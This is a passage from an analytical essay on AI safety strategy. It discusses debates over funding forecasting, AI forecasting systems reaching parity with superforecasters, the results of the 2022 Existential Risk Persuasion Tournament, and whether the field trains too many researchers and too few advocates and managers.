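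He thought supporters had started with a tool and then looked for a problem, much as cryptocurrency enthusiasts did. If forecasts were valuable, he argued, most of the money would go to teams of forecasters working on important questions rather than to more platforms and software. He accepted that it had once been reasonable to bet on a big success, but argued that a funder who makes such bets has to stop when the success doesn't come. He thought the funding continues because forecasting is fun, has become part of the community's culture, and lets someone spend an evening moving a market from 57% to 53% and feel that they have improved the world's understanding.

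Abramovitch was the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold for about a year and has made a mid-five-figure sum on prediction markets. He would gain status if people thought forecasting was useful, so his conclusion goes against his own interest. Josh Rosenberg, who replied to him, is chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, which he co-founded with the psychologist Philip Tetlock and others. The institute has received tens of millions of dollars in grants. Rosenberg disclosed this interest at the start, but Abramovitch still reminded him that it is hard to convince people of something when their jobs depend on not believing it.

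Rosenberg agreed with much of the criticism and said he was uncertain whether forecasting research would have enough impact. But he said that it had already informed some very important decisions, most of which he couldn't describe in public, and that the institute advises government agencies and AI companies. He thought the fair comparison was with think tanks and groups such as Epoch AI, whose benefits are also hard to trace. His best example was economic policy, where governments will probably spend billions of dollars, with advice from economists, responding to AI's effects on jobs and growth. Some people at Epoch AI think that leading economists badly underestimate those effects. A dated record of what each group expected would help governments later decide whom to believe, and would cost very little compared with that spending.

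He also pointed out that people already act on forecasts about AI. 80,000 Hours gives career advice based on when powerful AI might arrive, and Amodei's prediction of "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" by 2027 shapes much of what Anthropic does. This is good evidence that predictions matter, but weaker evidence for tournaments and panels, because neither Amodei's prediction nor *AI 2027* came out of one. It could equally suggest that vivid stories change more minds than probabilities with good accuracy scores.

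One reader noticed that nearly all the substance of Rosenberg's reply came from its AI examples, and argued that forecasting should therefore compete for funding with other AI safety work and meet the same standard. Rosenberg accepted the comparison, since most of his institute's funding already goes to work on AI. The reader also objected that forecasts can influence a decision without improving it. A researcher who runs a social science forecasting platform defended forecasting work but conceded that most organisations interested in forecasts won't do anything substantive with them.

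Abramovitch is more persuasive about general-purpose platforms, which have had years and plenty of money to produce a clear success. His case is weaker against panels and trend measurements, which are only a few years old and produce results that other people can use. Confidentiality shouldn't prevent a better test of whether forecasts change decisions. Officials could write down what they plan to do and why before their agency receives a forecast, and afterwards record whether the plan changed. After thirty or forty such cases, Rosenberg could publish the totals without naming anybody.

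Coefficient announced in February 2026 that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund, which closed on 30 March. It had planned to spend $8 to $10 million on a round of projects that used AI for forecasting and reasoning, but told applicants to expect fewer grants. It still makes what it calls key forecasting grants through other funds, including its AI fund. Forecasters who work on AI therefore have to compete with other AI projects for its money, much as Rosenberg's critic wanted.

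### AI takes over the estimating

Cheap AI forecasts may change forecasters' work more than any funder does. Scott Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, on Astral Codex Ten, describes asking a system from the company FutureSearch how likely it was that Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. The system used several AI agents, cited 212 sources and answered 7%. It took five minutes and cost $8, while a team of human superforecasters could have taken weeks and charged tens of thousands of dollars. A rival system from Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5 to 10%. Their agreement doesn't show that they are right, since they may have used the same sources.

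The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters. Some of its questions are generated automatically from data such as share prices. Others come from prediction platforms and more often require judgement about one-off events. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on the platform questions.

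Good Judgment objected that the superforecasters had last answered in July 2024, so the institute had to estimate how they would do on today's questions. They had also worked mostly alone and rarely updated their answers, although earlier experiments had shown that teams do better. The institute acknowledged that its estimate gets less reliable with time and planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn.

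Good Judgment also suspects that the systems copy prediction markets. When an older model, GPT-4.5, could see market prices, its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with them. A bot that repeats market prices would be useless for most questions in AI safety, which have no market. But copying can't be the whole explanation. A forecaster has to disagree with a market's prices to make money on it, and a founder told Alexander that his company's AI had turned $35 into $2 million on the betting site Kalshi in seven months.

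Metaculus avoids relying on old human answers by having professional forecasters answer some of the same questions as the bots each season. Metaculus reports 173 bots and 297 questions for spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's scores against the professionals, where zero would be a tie.

| Season | Bots' score per question | Was the professionals' lead statistically significant? |
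|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

In the summer, ten professionals led a team of the top ten bots by 0.26 points a question, with a p-value of 0.935. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. This doesn't prove that they are equal. Metaculus calculated a plausible range of −4.87 to +2.37 for the bots' score in spring, so either side could have been somewhat better. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot in the summer, but the bots had been 20 points behind a year earlier.

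Some human forecasters have changed their minds as well. In 2025, Robert de Neufville wrote that the best language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he says they are now close. He works with Preseen, but results from the Metaculus Cup support his claim, since AI systems held five of the top ten places in August.

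This makes it hard for a funder to justify paying people to produce ordinary probabilities. A grantmaker could get a forecast for each of a hundred proposals for about $800. Junior forecasters will probably find less work, and experienced ones will spend more time deciding what to ask, checking the answers and explaining them to people who have to act.

### Questions that are harder to test

Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, asked people at the Forecasting Research Institute what AI forecasters still hadn't shown they could do. One gap is conditional forecasting, which means estimating what will happen if something else happens first, such as how likely a serious AI accident is by 2030 if Congress passes a licensing law for AI. This is much closer to what a policy specialist needs to know than whether Congress will pass the law. When the institute tested AI systems about a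 year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions. Its staff thought AI systems were still behind the best superforecasters, and were working on a better test.

Conditional forecasts are hard to score because the condition often never comes true. If Congress passes no licensing law, for example, nobody learns whether a forecast of accidents under that law was accurate. Even an accurate forecast can mislead a policy specialist who wants to know what the law would cause. Congress might pass the law only after a frightening accident, at a time when more accidents were likely anyway. Accidents would then be more common in futures with the law than in futures without it, even if the law prevented some. The law's effect can't be observed directly either, because nobody sees what would have happened if Congress had chosen differently.

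The institute gets round this by using *Freeciv*, a free strategy game modelled on *Civilization*. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and replay it many times to see what the decision caused, then check whether AI systems predicted those effects. Because a game is far simpler than a legislature, accurate predictions wouldn't prove that the systems could judge a real law, but poor ones would be a strong warning that they couldn't.

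Superforecasters and AI systems have also tended to underestimate progress in AI itself, while AI experts have often done better. Alexander asked two AI systems how likely the United States and China were to agree on a treaty to slow AI, with checks on activity in data centres. One gave a probability of 1% and the other 2.2%. Alexander's own movement has put a lot of money and effort into such a treaty, and he decided that the question was too unusual for the systems to be reliable.

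He may be right, though this is also a convenient belief. Either way, a 1% forecast wouldn't settle whether to keep working on the treaty. That depends on how much further advocacy would change the chance, which nobody had asked either system to estimate. If another $10 million of advocacy would raise the chance from 1% to 2%, it could be an excellent use of the money, provided the treaty would greatly reduce the risk of catastrophe. If it would raise the chance only to 1.001%, almost any other use would be better.

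Coefficient made a similar complaint about ordinary forecasting questions in its request for proposals. A candidate's chance of winning an election might rise from 45% to 60% without giving most people a reason to act differently. Coefficient asked for tools that break a vague worry into smaller questions with measurable answers, which it considers especially important for catastrophic risks because direct feedback is so rare. For the treaty, these might include whether inspectors will be able to detect a hidden training run by 2028, or whether Chinese officials will agree to a trial inspection of one data centre. An AI system can suggest a hundred such questions in a minute, but picking the few whose answers would change a funder's plans requires someone who knows those plans. No tournament yet scores people on how well they choose questions in this way.

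## Whether AI experts or skilled forecasters predict AI better

AI experts know much more about the technology than superforecasters do, but few of them have a record of accurate predictions. A funder or government that wants to know what AI will do has to decide how much weight to give each group. The largest direct comparison comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

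### The 2022 tournament

According to the Forecasting Research Institute, 80 of the 169 participants were superforecasters and 89 were experts on AI, nuclear war, biological risks or climate change. They debated 59 questions, according to Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which relies heavily on their forecasts. Some questions had answers within two years, such as how much the most expensive AI training run would cost by 2024. Others asked for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2030, 2050 or 2100. "Extinction" meant fewer than 5,000 people left alive, according to Scott Alexander's *The Extinction Tournament* on Astral Codex Ten, and a "catastrophe" meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

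Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined online teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their answers. Next, the organisers merged the teams so that superforecasters and experts could argue with each other. In the last stage, each team looked at what the other teams had said and revised again. Participants also wrote more than five million words in total explaining their reasons.

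Promising people money for being right about 2100 isn't a useful incentive. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, explained that the organisers set money aside for accuracy bonuses in 2024 and 2030, but only for the shorter-run questions. For the distant ones, they asked people what they believed and also rewarded them for predicting what superforecasters and experts would say. Karger's team had tried this on 1,500 members of the public, using questions that resolved soon. People paid for matching superforecasters did about as well as people paid for being right, and both groups did better than people who were paid nothing. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the method works for events eighty years away. In any case, the tournament's best-known figures are the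 beliefs people gave without any reward.

| Median forecast for 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| Extinction from natural causes, such as an asteroid | 0.004% | Almost the same |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2% |

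Karger had expected that experts might exaggerate every small risk, but their agreement with forecasters about natural causes counts against this. Both groups used the long record of asteroid strikes that geologists and astronomers work from, and they reached the same answer. They disagreed most about events that have never happened.

### Why so few people changed their minds

Before the debates, the AI experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction caused by AI was 6%, and the superforecasters' was 0.5%. By the end, the figures were 3% and 0.38%. The gap had halved in percentage points, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters'. Karger put little weight on this narrowing, because news about AI safety during those months might have reassured the experts. Dropouts might also explain some of it. A reader of the full report noted in a comment on the Forecasting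 Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

The debates could have been better. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, wrote that he hadn't noticed anyone with substantial machine learning expertise among the people he dealt with. The organisers asked everyone to cover at least 15 questions, but McCluskey would have preferred to debate a few important ones, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. Another participant recalled waiting more than a week for replies from a team of a dozen mostly anonymous people. Karger saw an expert justify a forecast by citing the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, and a superforecaster reply that this was one philosopher's opinion, not evidence.

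More time and better conversation did little to narrow the disagreement, though. The institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed even more strongly. The worried group put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. Each person spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject, and Karger thinks they understood each other's arguments by the end, but their estimates barely changed.

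Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, and did so more freely when the results would come too late to embarrass them. The people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, which fits this explanation. They also overestimated how worried others were. This pattern is a reason to trust their long-range forecasts less, but it gives little evidence of how large the risk is.

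The wording of a question can also matter more than the arguments. When the institute surveyed the public, the median probability given for extinction caused by AI was 2%. It then showed the same people a list of unlikely events with known probabilities, such as death by lightning, and their median fell to one in 30 million. Some people seem to have picked the lowest number on the list. By 2024 the institute hadn't tried this on experts or superforecasters. One of its staff expected a smaller effect, because experts had already thought about the subject and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but the public's answer fell by a factor of 600,000, and even an effect a thousand times weaker would be larger than the disagreement between the two groups.

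Neither group was a random sample. Three superforecasters told Karger they wouldn't take part because they thought the experts were wrong and the questions weren't worth their time. Some of the most worried experts may have stayed away because they were busy trying to reduce the risks. Both kinds of absence would make the measured gap between the groups smaller than the true one. But 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, against 9% of the superforecasters. Worry about AI is common in that movement, so this probably raised the experts' figure.

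Alexander wondered whether forecasts from before ChatGPT were out of date. On Metaculus, the estimated risk of an AI catastrophe rose from 6% to 15% in the year after the tournament. But when the institute asked a few participants again in May 2023, most kept their original answers.

### How the first 38 questions turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. The best and worst groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance. Experts and superforecasters both did far better than educated members of the public, whose scores would have placed them near the bottom 3% of participants.

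Both groups underestimated AI, but the superforecasters underestimated it more. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to the actual results on three standard tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
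| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The Brier score runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 1 for the worst possible one. On the olympiad question, the experts scored (0.086 − 1)², or about 0.84, and the superforecasters scored (0.023 − 1)², or about 0.95. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. By this measure, both groups were badly wrong and the difference between them is small.

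The experts thought a gold-level result nearly four times as likely as the superforecasters did, so someone who began with no preference between the two forecasts should have favoured the experts' by nearly four to one after July 2025. Multiplying the ratios for all four results gives about 65 to one, but this greatly overstates the evidence. The same burst of progress in language models lay behind all four results, which makes them closer to one surprise than to four. The results are still decent evidence that the experts had a better sense of how fast AI would improve.

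Superforecasters predicted climate technology more accurately than experts did. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, when superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, but this made their forecasts more accurate only for AI.

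Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. Many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and these rules do well on both. Suppose the true chance of some attack within two years is 2%. A rule that assumes no attack gets a perfect score 98% of the time. In those cases, a person who says 2% loses a little, and a person who says 10% loses more. People also adjust the trend, and many of their adjustments make the forecast worse.

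Taking the median of everyone's answers improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. If the right answer is 100 and five people say 60, 80, 105, 130 and 170, the median is 105, which is much closer than the other four answers. This works because some people guess too high and others too low. The median can't correct a mistake that nearly everyone shares, such as expecting cheap hydrogen. The median forecasts were slightly more accurate than assuming no change, though the evidence for this is weak, and they were no more accurate than extending the trend.

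### Forecasts made since the tournament

The tournament's forecasts are now four years old. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Todd checked more recent forecasts against 18 months of progress. He took rough numbers from his March 2025 article and formal forecasts he made that August for the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, and compared them with predictions by superforecasters, AI researchers, the public and company leaders.

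Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed that by July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics in about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, according to Todd, though formal validation could take several years.

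Todd acknowledges that some of his own forecasts were wrong. He expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but the best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September. He expected 23% on a test of competitive programming by the end of 2026, and AI passed 50% a year before then. He gave AI a 7% chance of solving a famous mathematics problem by the end of 2027. His forecast of how long a task AI could complete looks about right, and his revenue forecast of $225 billion may be too high. Like most forecasters, he correctly expected little effect on employment or economic growth so far.

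He traces his errors partly to how he read trends. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he often forecast something halfway between the old and new pace in case the faster pace didn't last. He also treated benchmark scores as if they rose in equal steps, when early progress is closer to repeated doubling. A model whose score has doubled from 2% to 4% may well later go from 10% to 20%, rather than to 12%.

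Todd's scoring is limited because many of the forecasts concern benchmarks and revenue, which rose together during one unusually fast period. It also covers only five of his own formal forecasts, three of which fell inside the range he gave.

Epoch AI, the AI Futures Project and the AI Digest checked a larger set of forecasts for 2025, which the AI Digest had collected from 421 people, mostly its own readers. Nearly three-quarters had some experience in AI, though usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The group's median forecast for the FrontierMath benchmark was 40%, and AI scored 40.7%. It was nearly exact on a test of machine-learning research and slightly overestimated AI's score on a test of fixing software. On professional cybersecurity tasks, the group expected 62%, and AI reached 82%.

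These readers forecast FrontierMath correctly around the start of 2025, months before Todd gave a lower forecast for a date a year later. They read a newsletter about fast AI progress, and expecting rapid improvement may have helped them, since it came. But respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were slightly less accurate than those who expected them later, though the difference could be chance.

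Even this group expected the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach only $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technological advancement as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did. Anyone can forecast benchmark scores by extending the trend in past scores, but people are worse at forecasting how AI progress will affect the world.

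Superforecasters don't always expect slower AI progress than experts do. In February 2026, the institute's panel estimated when AI would beat superforecasters' score on ForecastBench. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objects to calling this "bullish", because many of the superforecasters thought the test's design favoured AI and that a win wouldn't mean much. That is a fair point about the test, but they were still asked for a date. The institute reported likely parity in July 2026, so all three dates may prove too late, with the superforecasters' the closest. Forecasting is the subject superforecasters know best, which suggests that in 2022 they lacked knowledge of the particular field.

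### Do company leaders know something, or were they lucky?

In Todd's comparison, AI company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly. He says that anyone who expected their predictions for the next six months to come true in six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

One explanation for AI company leaders' record is inside knowledge. They see models months before the public does and know how much computing power their company has ordered. A leader who predicts that AI will do something by next spring may have already seen an early version do it. Leaders also help make their predictions come true, because they choose what to build and how much to spend on it. If this explains their record, their predictions about the next year or so deserve much more weight than those about 2035, because nobody has prototypes of the systems that will exist then.

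Leaders of AI companies also have reasons to predict fast progress. Such predictions attract investors and staff, and people who doubt that progress will be fast are less likely to found an AI company. Anyone who habitually predicts fast progress will look wise when progress is fast, even if they have no special insight. The tournament's climate results show how the same habit leads to poor forecasts when a technology disappoints. If hydrogen had become cheap and language models had stalled, people might now credit energy experts with foresight instead of AI companies.

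Todd's correction suggests that both explanations are true. Someone with good inside information and no bias shouldn't need up to three times as long as they said. But the readers in Epoch AI's survey who were most optimistic about AI didn't forecast any better for it, so optimism alone probably doesn't explain a good record.

If leaders predict well because they can see unreleased models, they should be better at predicting their own company's models than a rival's. They should also lose their advantage on questions such as unemployment, where seeing a secret prototype helps little and dramatic predictions have so far been wrong. It wouldn't be hard to test this by collecting all their public predictions as they make them, including the vague and forgotten ones, and scoring them.

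### What accuracy can tell us about strategy

Across the 38 resolved questions, the correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of long-run risks were all close to zero. The most and least accurate quarters of participants didn't hold distinctly different views about 2100. The institute therefore couldn't use short-run accuracy, as it had hoped, to judge whose views on long-run risk deserve the most trust. Neither the superforecasters' record nor the olympiad result proves that superforecasters or AI experts are right about the size of the danger.

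Another finding from 2023 is that participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk. This seems to favour the less worried side, but it measures how well someone knows what others believe, and Nanda's argument about feedback implies that a whole group can be wrong about strategy for years without finding out.

Short-run questions are a poor test of long-run views partly because worried and unworried people expect much the same things in the short run. Karger's team looked for questions about the next few years on which the most and least worried thirds of participants gave very different answers, and found very few. The later project with 22 people looked for events by 2030 that would bring the two sides together, but the best question it found was expected to close only about one percentage point of a 25-point gap.

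One of those questions was whether an organisation like METR would conclude that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics gave this about a 1% chance by 2030 and said such a finding would raise their estimate of the extinction risk from 0.1% to 1%. Even after that tenfold increase, their estimate would be far below the 25% that the worried group started with.

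More accurate timelines would not have closed the gap between superforecasters and experts in the tournament either. In a later survey, the institute asked superforecasters to assume that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, would exist by 2070. Their median probability of extinction caused by AI rose from 0.38% to 1%, still a third of the experts' figure. The rest of the disagreement was about what would happen once such AI existed. These questions included whether governments would restrain it and whether developers could make it safe, and Olympiad medals and revenue figures provide little evidence about either.

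A funder can sometimes avoid having to choose between the groups. Karger suggests trying a decision with both numbers to see whether it changes. Suppose a project would remove one-thousandth of the risk of extinction from AI. If that risk is 3%, as the experts forecast, the project would prevent three extinctions in 100,000 possible futures. If it is 0.38%, as the superforecasters forecast, the project would prevent about 0.4. If the next best use of the money would prevent 0.1 on the same scale, the project is the better choice on either forecast. If it would prevent one extinction, the choice depends on which group the funder believes. When Clancy tried to work out whether faster science is worth its risks, some of his results depended heavily on whose forecasts he used.

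Although their headline forecasts differed, both groups thought AI was a priority for extra resources. In the project with 22 people, the sceptics put the chance of AI causing extinction or a similarly terrible outcome within 1,000 years at 30%, and the worried group put it at 40%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about when such an outcome might happen, which still matters for strategy, as it did in the case of outside evaluators.

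The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts put the chance at 9% and superforecasters at 1%. If he does say so, the experts will have another success in predicting how fast AI improves. A superforecaster could admit that and still consistently put the chance of extinction at 1%.

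## Whether the field trains and funds too many researchers

Most training places in AI safety go to people who want to do research. By one count from April 2026, about 20 research fellowships would train 2,000 to 2,500 people that year, while seven fellowships for other kinds of work would train about 300. Critics think this leaves the field with too many people who can run experiments or write papers and too few who can manage a team, start an organisation or get a bill passed.

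### How research became the way in

An employer hiring an operations manager usually wants a sign that applicants understand and care about AI safety, and a well-known fellowship is one of the clearest. But most fellowships select for research ability, so a good organiser who is a mediocre researcher can't get in, and may then lose the operations job to a researcher who did.

A graduate of a selective pre-university programme made this argument in 2025, after six months of failed applications and about 30 hours of looking into the subject. The graduate found more than 20 full-time fellowships. Only three were for non-researchers, and each of those accepted at most 2% of applicants.

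The graduate also thought the filter put people in the wrong jobs. If fellowships take the top 5% of aspiring researchers, someone at the 94th percentile misses out, even if that person would be in the top 1% at working with governments. Some of those who get in then move on to advocacy or management, where they use their second-best skill. The percentiles are only an illustration, but the argument works as long as research ability and political ability aren't closely correlated.

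The two organisations that produced the April count run training programmes, and they called competent generalists one of the field's largest talent gaps. They drew on about 30 conversations with organisation leaders. They wrote that research openings often attract dozens of qualified applicants, while openings for other work may attract hundreds of applicants of whom only zero to five are competent, committed and familiar with the field. The two organisations had a reason to stress the gap, because they were announcing a three-month residency for 15 to 30 generalists.

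80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (January 2026) lists research managers, founders, communicators and executives who have run teams of 30 or more. Much of that list came from a conversation with Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of MATS, whose interview studies had already reported a shortage of managers. The generalist shortage therefore has fewer independent sources than the number of articles about it suggests.

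### How good the figures are

In late April 2026, a newcomer to the field reviewed everything they could find from the previous three years or so on its hiring needs. Several of the review's most striking figures are the reviewer's own and were unpublished at the time.

| Figure | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| People finishing research fellowships in 2026 | 2,000–2,500 | No source given, but the same as the two organisations' figure |
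| Acceptance rate at many research fellowships | Under 3% | Reviewer's unpublished research |
| Fellowships for policy and governance | 15–20 | Reviewer's rough count |
| People finishing policy fellowships each year | Mid-hundreds | Reviewer's best guess |
| Policy fellowships that left places empty | At least a few | Reviewer's unpublished research |

The reviewer had worked around AI safety for four months and acknowledged relying heavily on MATS and Coefficient Giving's grantmakers. It's also unclear how many of the 2,000 to 2,500 are policy fellows, since some research fellowships cover policy research.

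The largest figure is hard to reconcile with the size of the field. If about 1,400 people work in AI safety, the fellowships train more people each year than the field employs. MATS says that 80% of its alumni went on to work in AI safety. If the same were true of all fellows, the field would have gained at least 1,600 people in 2026 and more than doubled. Kidd estimates that the number of working researchers grows by about 25% a year, which would be 350 people in a field of 1,400.

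Some of the difference must come from people who complete two or three fellowships, and some from short or part-time programmes whose participants never meant to change careers. The headcount may also be too low. But if much of the difference comes from people who finish a fellowship, look for a safety job and don't find one, that would be the best evidence that the field trains too many researchers. Nobody seems to have published how many such people there are. The reviewer doubted that 80% holds across all programmes, and the graduate who calculated a similar rate for several of them admitted judging by eye who counted as working in AI safety.

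### Hiring managers from elsewhere

Employers can get round the filter by hiring experienced people from outside the field. The graduate imagined two candidates for a senior job managing people. One did a MATS fellowship, became a safety researcher and was promoted to research manager. The other has a business degree and years of management experience at a technology company, and discovered AI safety in mid-career. The graduate thought employers would wrongly favour the first because the fellowship makes that candidate look more committed.

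Someone with long experience of hiring replied that they would pick the first candidate, but for a different reason. They had taught researchers to be adequate managers, but they couldn't teach the second candidate enough about the technology to set good priorities. A former civil servant agreed, and described teaching mathematics to non-technical staff at a charity, who all dropped out.

A small 2026 interview project found some evidence on the other side. One organisation had hired a senior professional with no background in AI safety to deal with outside institutions. That person learned enough about the field in weeks and made the organisation much more effective. Several interviewees thought this was normal for generalist jobs, since professional judgement takes years to learn and the field's ideas take only weeks. A reader who had run a small AI safety group suspected that people who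 say this have low standards.

How much someone needs to know about AI safety probably depends on the job. A finance director needs to know very little about misaligned AI. Someone choosing which research projects to support needs to know a lot, and may not notice gaps in their knowledge. Research managers are somewhere in between: 80,000 Hours says they need some familiarity with the research but often don't have to be great researchers, and suggests project managers and executive coaches as candidates. Employers could help most by saying which jobs really need years in the field, because outsiders currently have to guess.

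### Policy ideas without advocates

In policy work, the complaint is instead that too many people write about policy. Jason Green-Lowe made this case in 2025 in *An Activist View of AI Governance*, a series of seven posts. He was executive director of the Center for AI Policy, a Washington group that lobbied Congress for strong AI safety laws. His first post asked readers for money to keep the centre open after the main AI safety funders had rejected it, and later posts criticised those funders. The centre has since run out of money and stopped most of its work.

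Green-Lowe estimated that the United States had three AI governance researchers for every advocate, and fewer than 60 full-time advocates in all. He thought the ratio should be reversed, because policy ideas don't spread on their own. He estimated that the average congressional aide has 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI. Somebody has to turn a paper into the text of a bill, find a member of Congress to sponsor it and keep answering the companies that oppose it. He listed eleven policies that researchers had proposed, often several years earlier, and that nobody had drafted in detail or taken to legislators. If that many proposals still need this work, adding an advocate is worth much more than publishing another paper.

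A former colleague put the ratio closer to five to one. The colleague was 90% confident that between 1% and 15% of AI safety funding went to direct advocacy. The range is wide because funders don't publish all their grants. Someone else who knew the field's funding well gave a best guess of 2.5%.

Some of this imbalance comes from American tax law. Donations to groups that mainly lobby aren't tax-deductible, and many foundations can't give to them at all. A funder who values advocacy and research equally could still find research much easier to fund.

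An idea can also go unused because it depends on an unsolved technical problem. Green-Lowe's list would be stronger evidence if it separated such policies from those that only needed an advocate. His point about general papers on the pros and cons of regulation is stronger, because a congressional aide has no time to read them and a drafter can't easily turn them into law.

### Four researchers for every advocate

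Green-Lowe suspected that funders prefer research because most of their staff have research backgrounds. To check, he read the public biographies and LinkedIn profiles of people who evaluate AI safety grants at five funders: the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund, Macroscopic Ventures, Longview and Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). He looked for people who had worked full-time in politics or government for several years, including some experience persuading people to take a political position. He didn't count work at a policy think tank as advocacy.

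He then counted people with less experience as fractions of an advocate. Someone with about a year of internships or side projects, for example, counted as 15% of an advocate.

| Background | People | Counted as advocates | Counted as researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear political experience | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Borderline | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Minor political experience | 10 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Mainly academic-style research | 15 | 0 | 15 |
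| Total | 31 | 5 | 19 |

The ratio of researchers to advocates was 19 to 5, which he rounded to four to one. It depends a good deal on the weights, though no sensible choice would put advocates in the majority. If all five borderline cases counted fully as advocates, the ratio would be 16.5 to 7.5, or about two to one. If only the clear cases in the first and last rows counted, it would be 15 to one. Some of the borderline cases were positions that Longview hadn't filled yet. He counted a few recent graduates as researchers because university had shaped most of their experience, and he left out the Survival and Flourishing Fund's anonymous recommenders and the outside experts whom funders consult.

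It's harder to show that the staff's background caused the funding pattern. Green-Lowe reached that conclusion mostly by elimination, having argued in earlier posts that there was no good reason to prefer research. But a field with few advocates has few to hire as grantmakers, so the shortage of advocates may also explain the staffing.

He also published the letter in which Open Philanthropy turned down his centre. The funder doubted the centre's "political aptitudes" and said its lobbying record wasn't strong enough, but added that several other advocacy organisations were doing great work, so the rejection reads as a judgement on one group rather than on advocacy. The former colleague, who largely agreed with Green-Lowe about the funders, conceded that the centre had hired too quickly, put people in jobs that didn't suit them and lost two of its founding members early. The staff census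 is better evidence of a bias than the centre's failure to get funding. Even so, Green-Lowe was right to ask how a team with so little political experience had assessed anyone's political aptitude.

### What a funder could say in reply

An AI governance grantmaker gave the April reviewer several reasons for not hiring more veterans of politics, including that advocacy teaches less than people think. Feedback is slow and weak, and advocates often disagree strongly about which of their actions helped. Green-Lowe's centre held 406 meetings with congressional offices in under two years and got three of them to change draft bills in ways it thought would improve safety. None of those bills passed, and someone who had worked at the centre for those two years would still find it hard to say how much the work had helped.

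Over ten years, advocates learn a lot about what can pass. A funder has to judge both whether a lobbying plan is realistic and how much the bill would reduce the risk. In 2025, funders' staff were much better equipped to judge how much a bill would reduce the risk than whether it could pass.

The grantmaker also said it was hard to find people with political experience who shared the funder's aims. An experienced lobbyist might steer money towards bills that can pass, or towards AI's effects on jobs, because those are easier to sell. The grantmaker thought it was usually safer to hire a committed young person and let them learn. The hiring problem is real, but the grantmaker had also started young and so was defending their own route into the job. A funder could also put an experienced lobbyist on a team whose other members keep its aims in view. Green-Lowe did something like this, hiring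 specialists with at least a decade on Capitol Hill because he didn't trust his own judgement of tactics. Open Philanthropy had hired one political expert by the time he finished the series.

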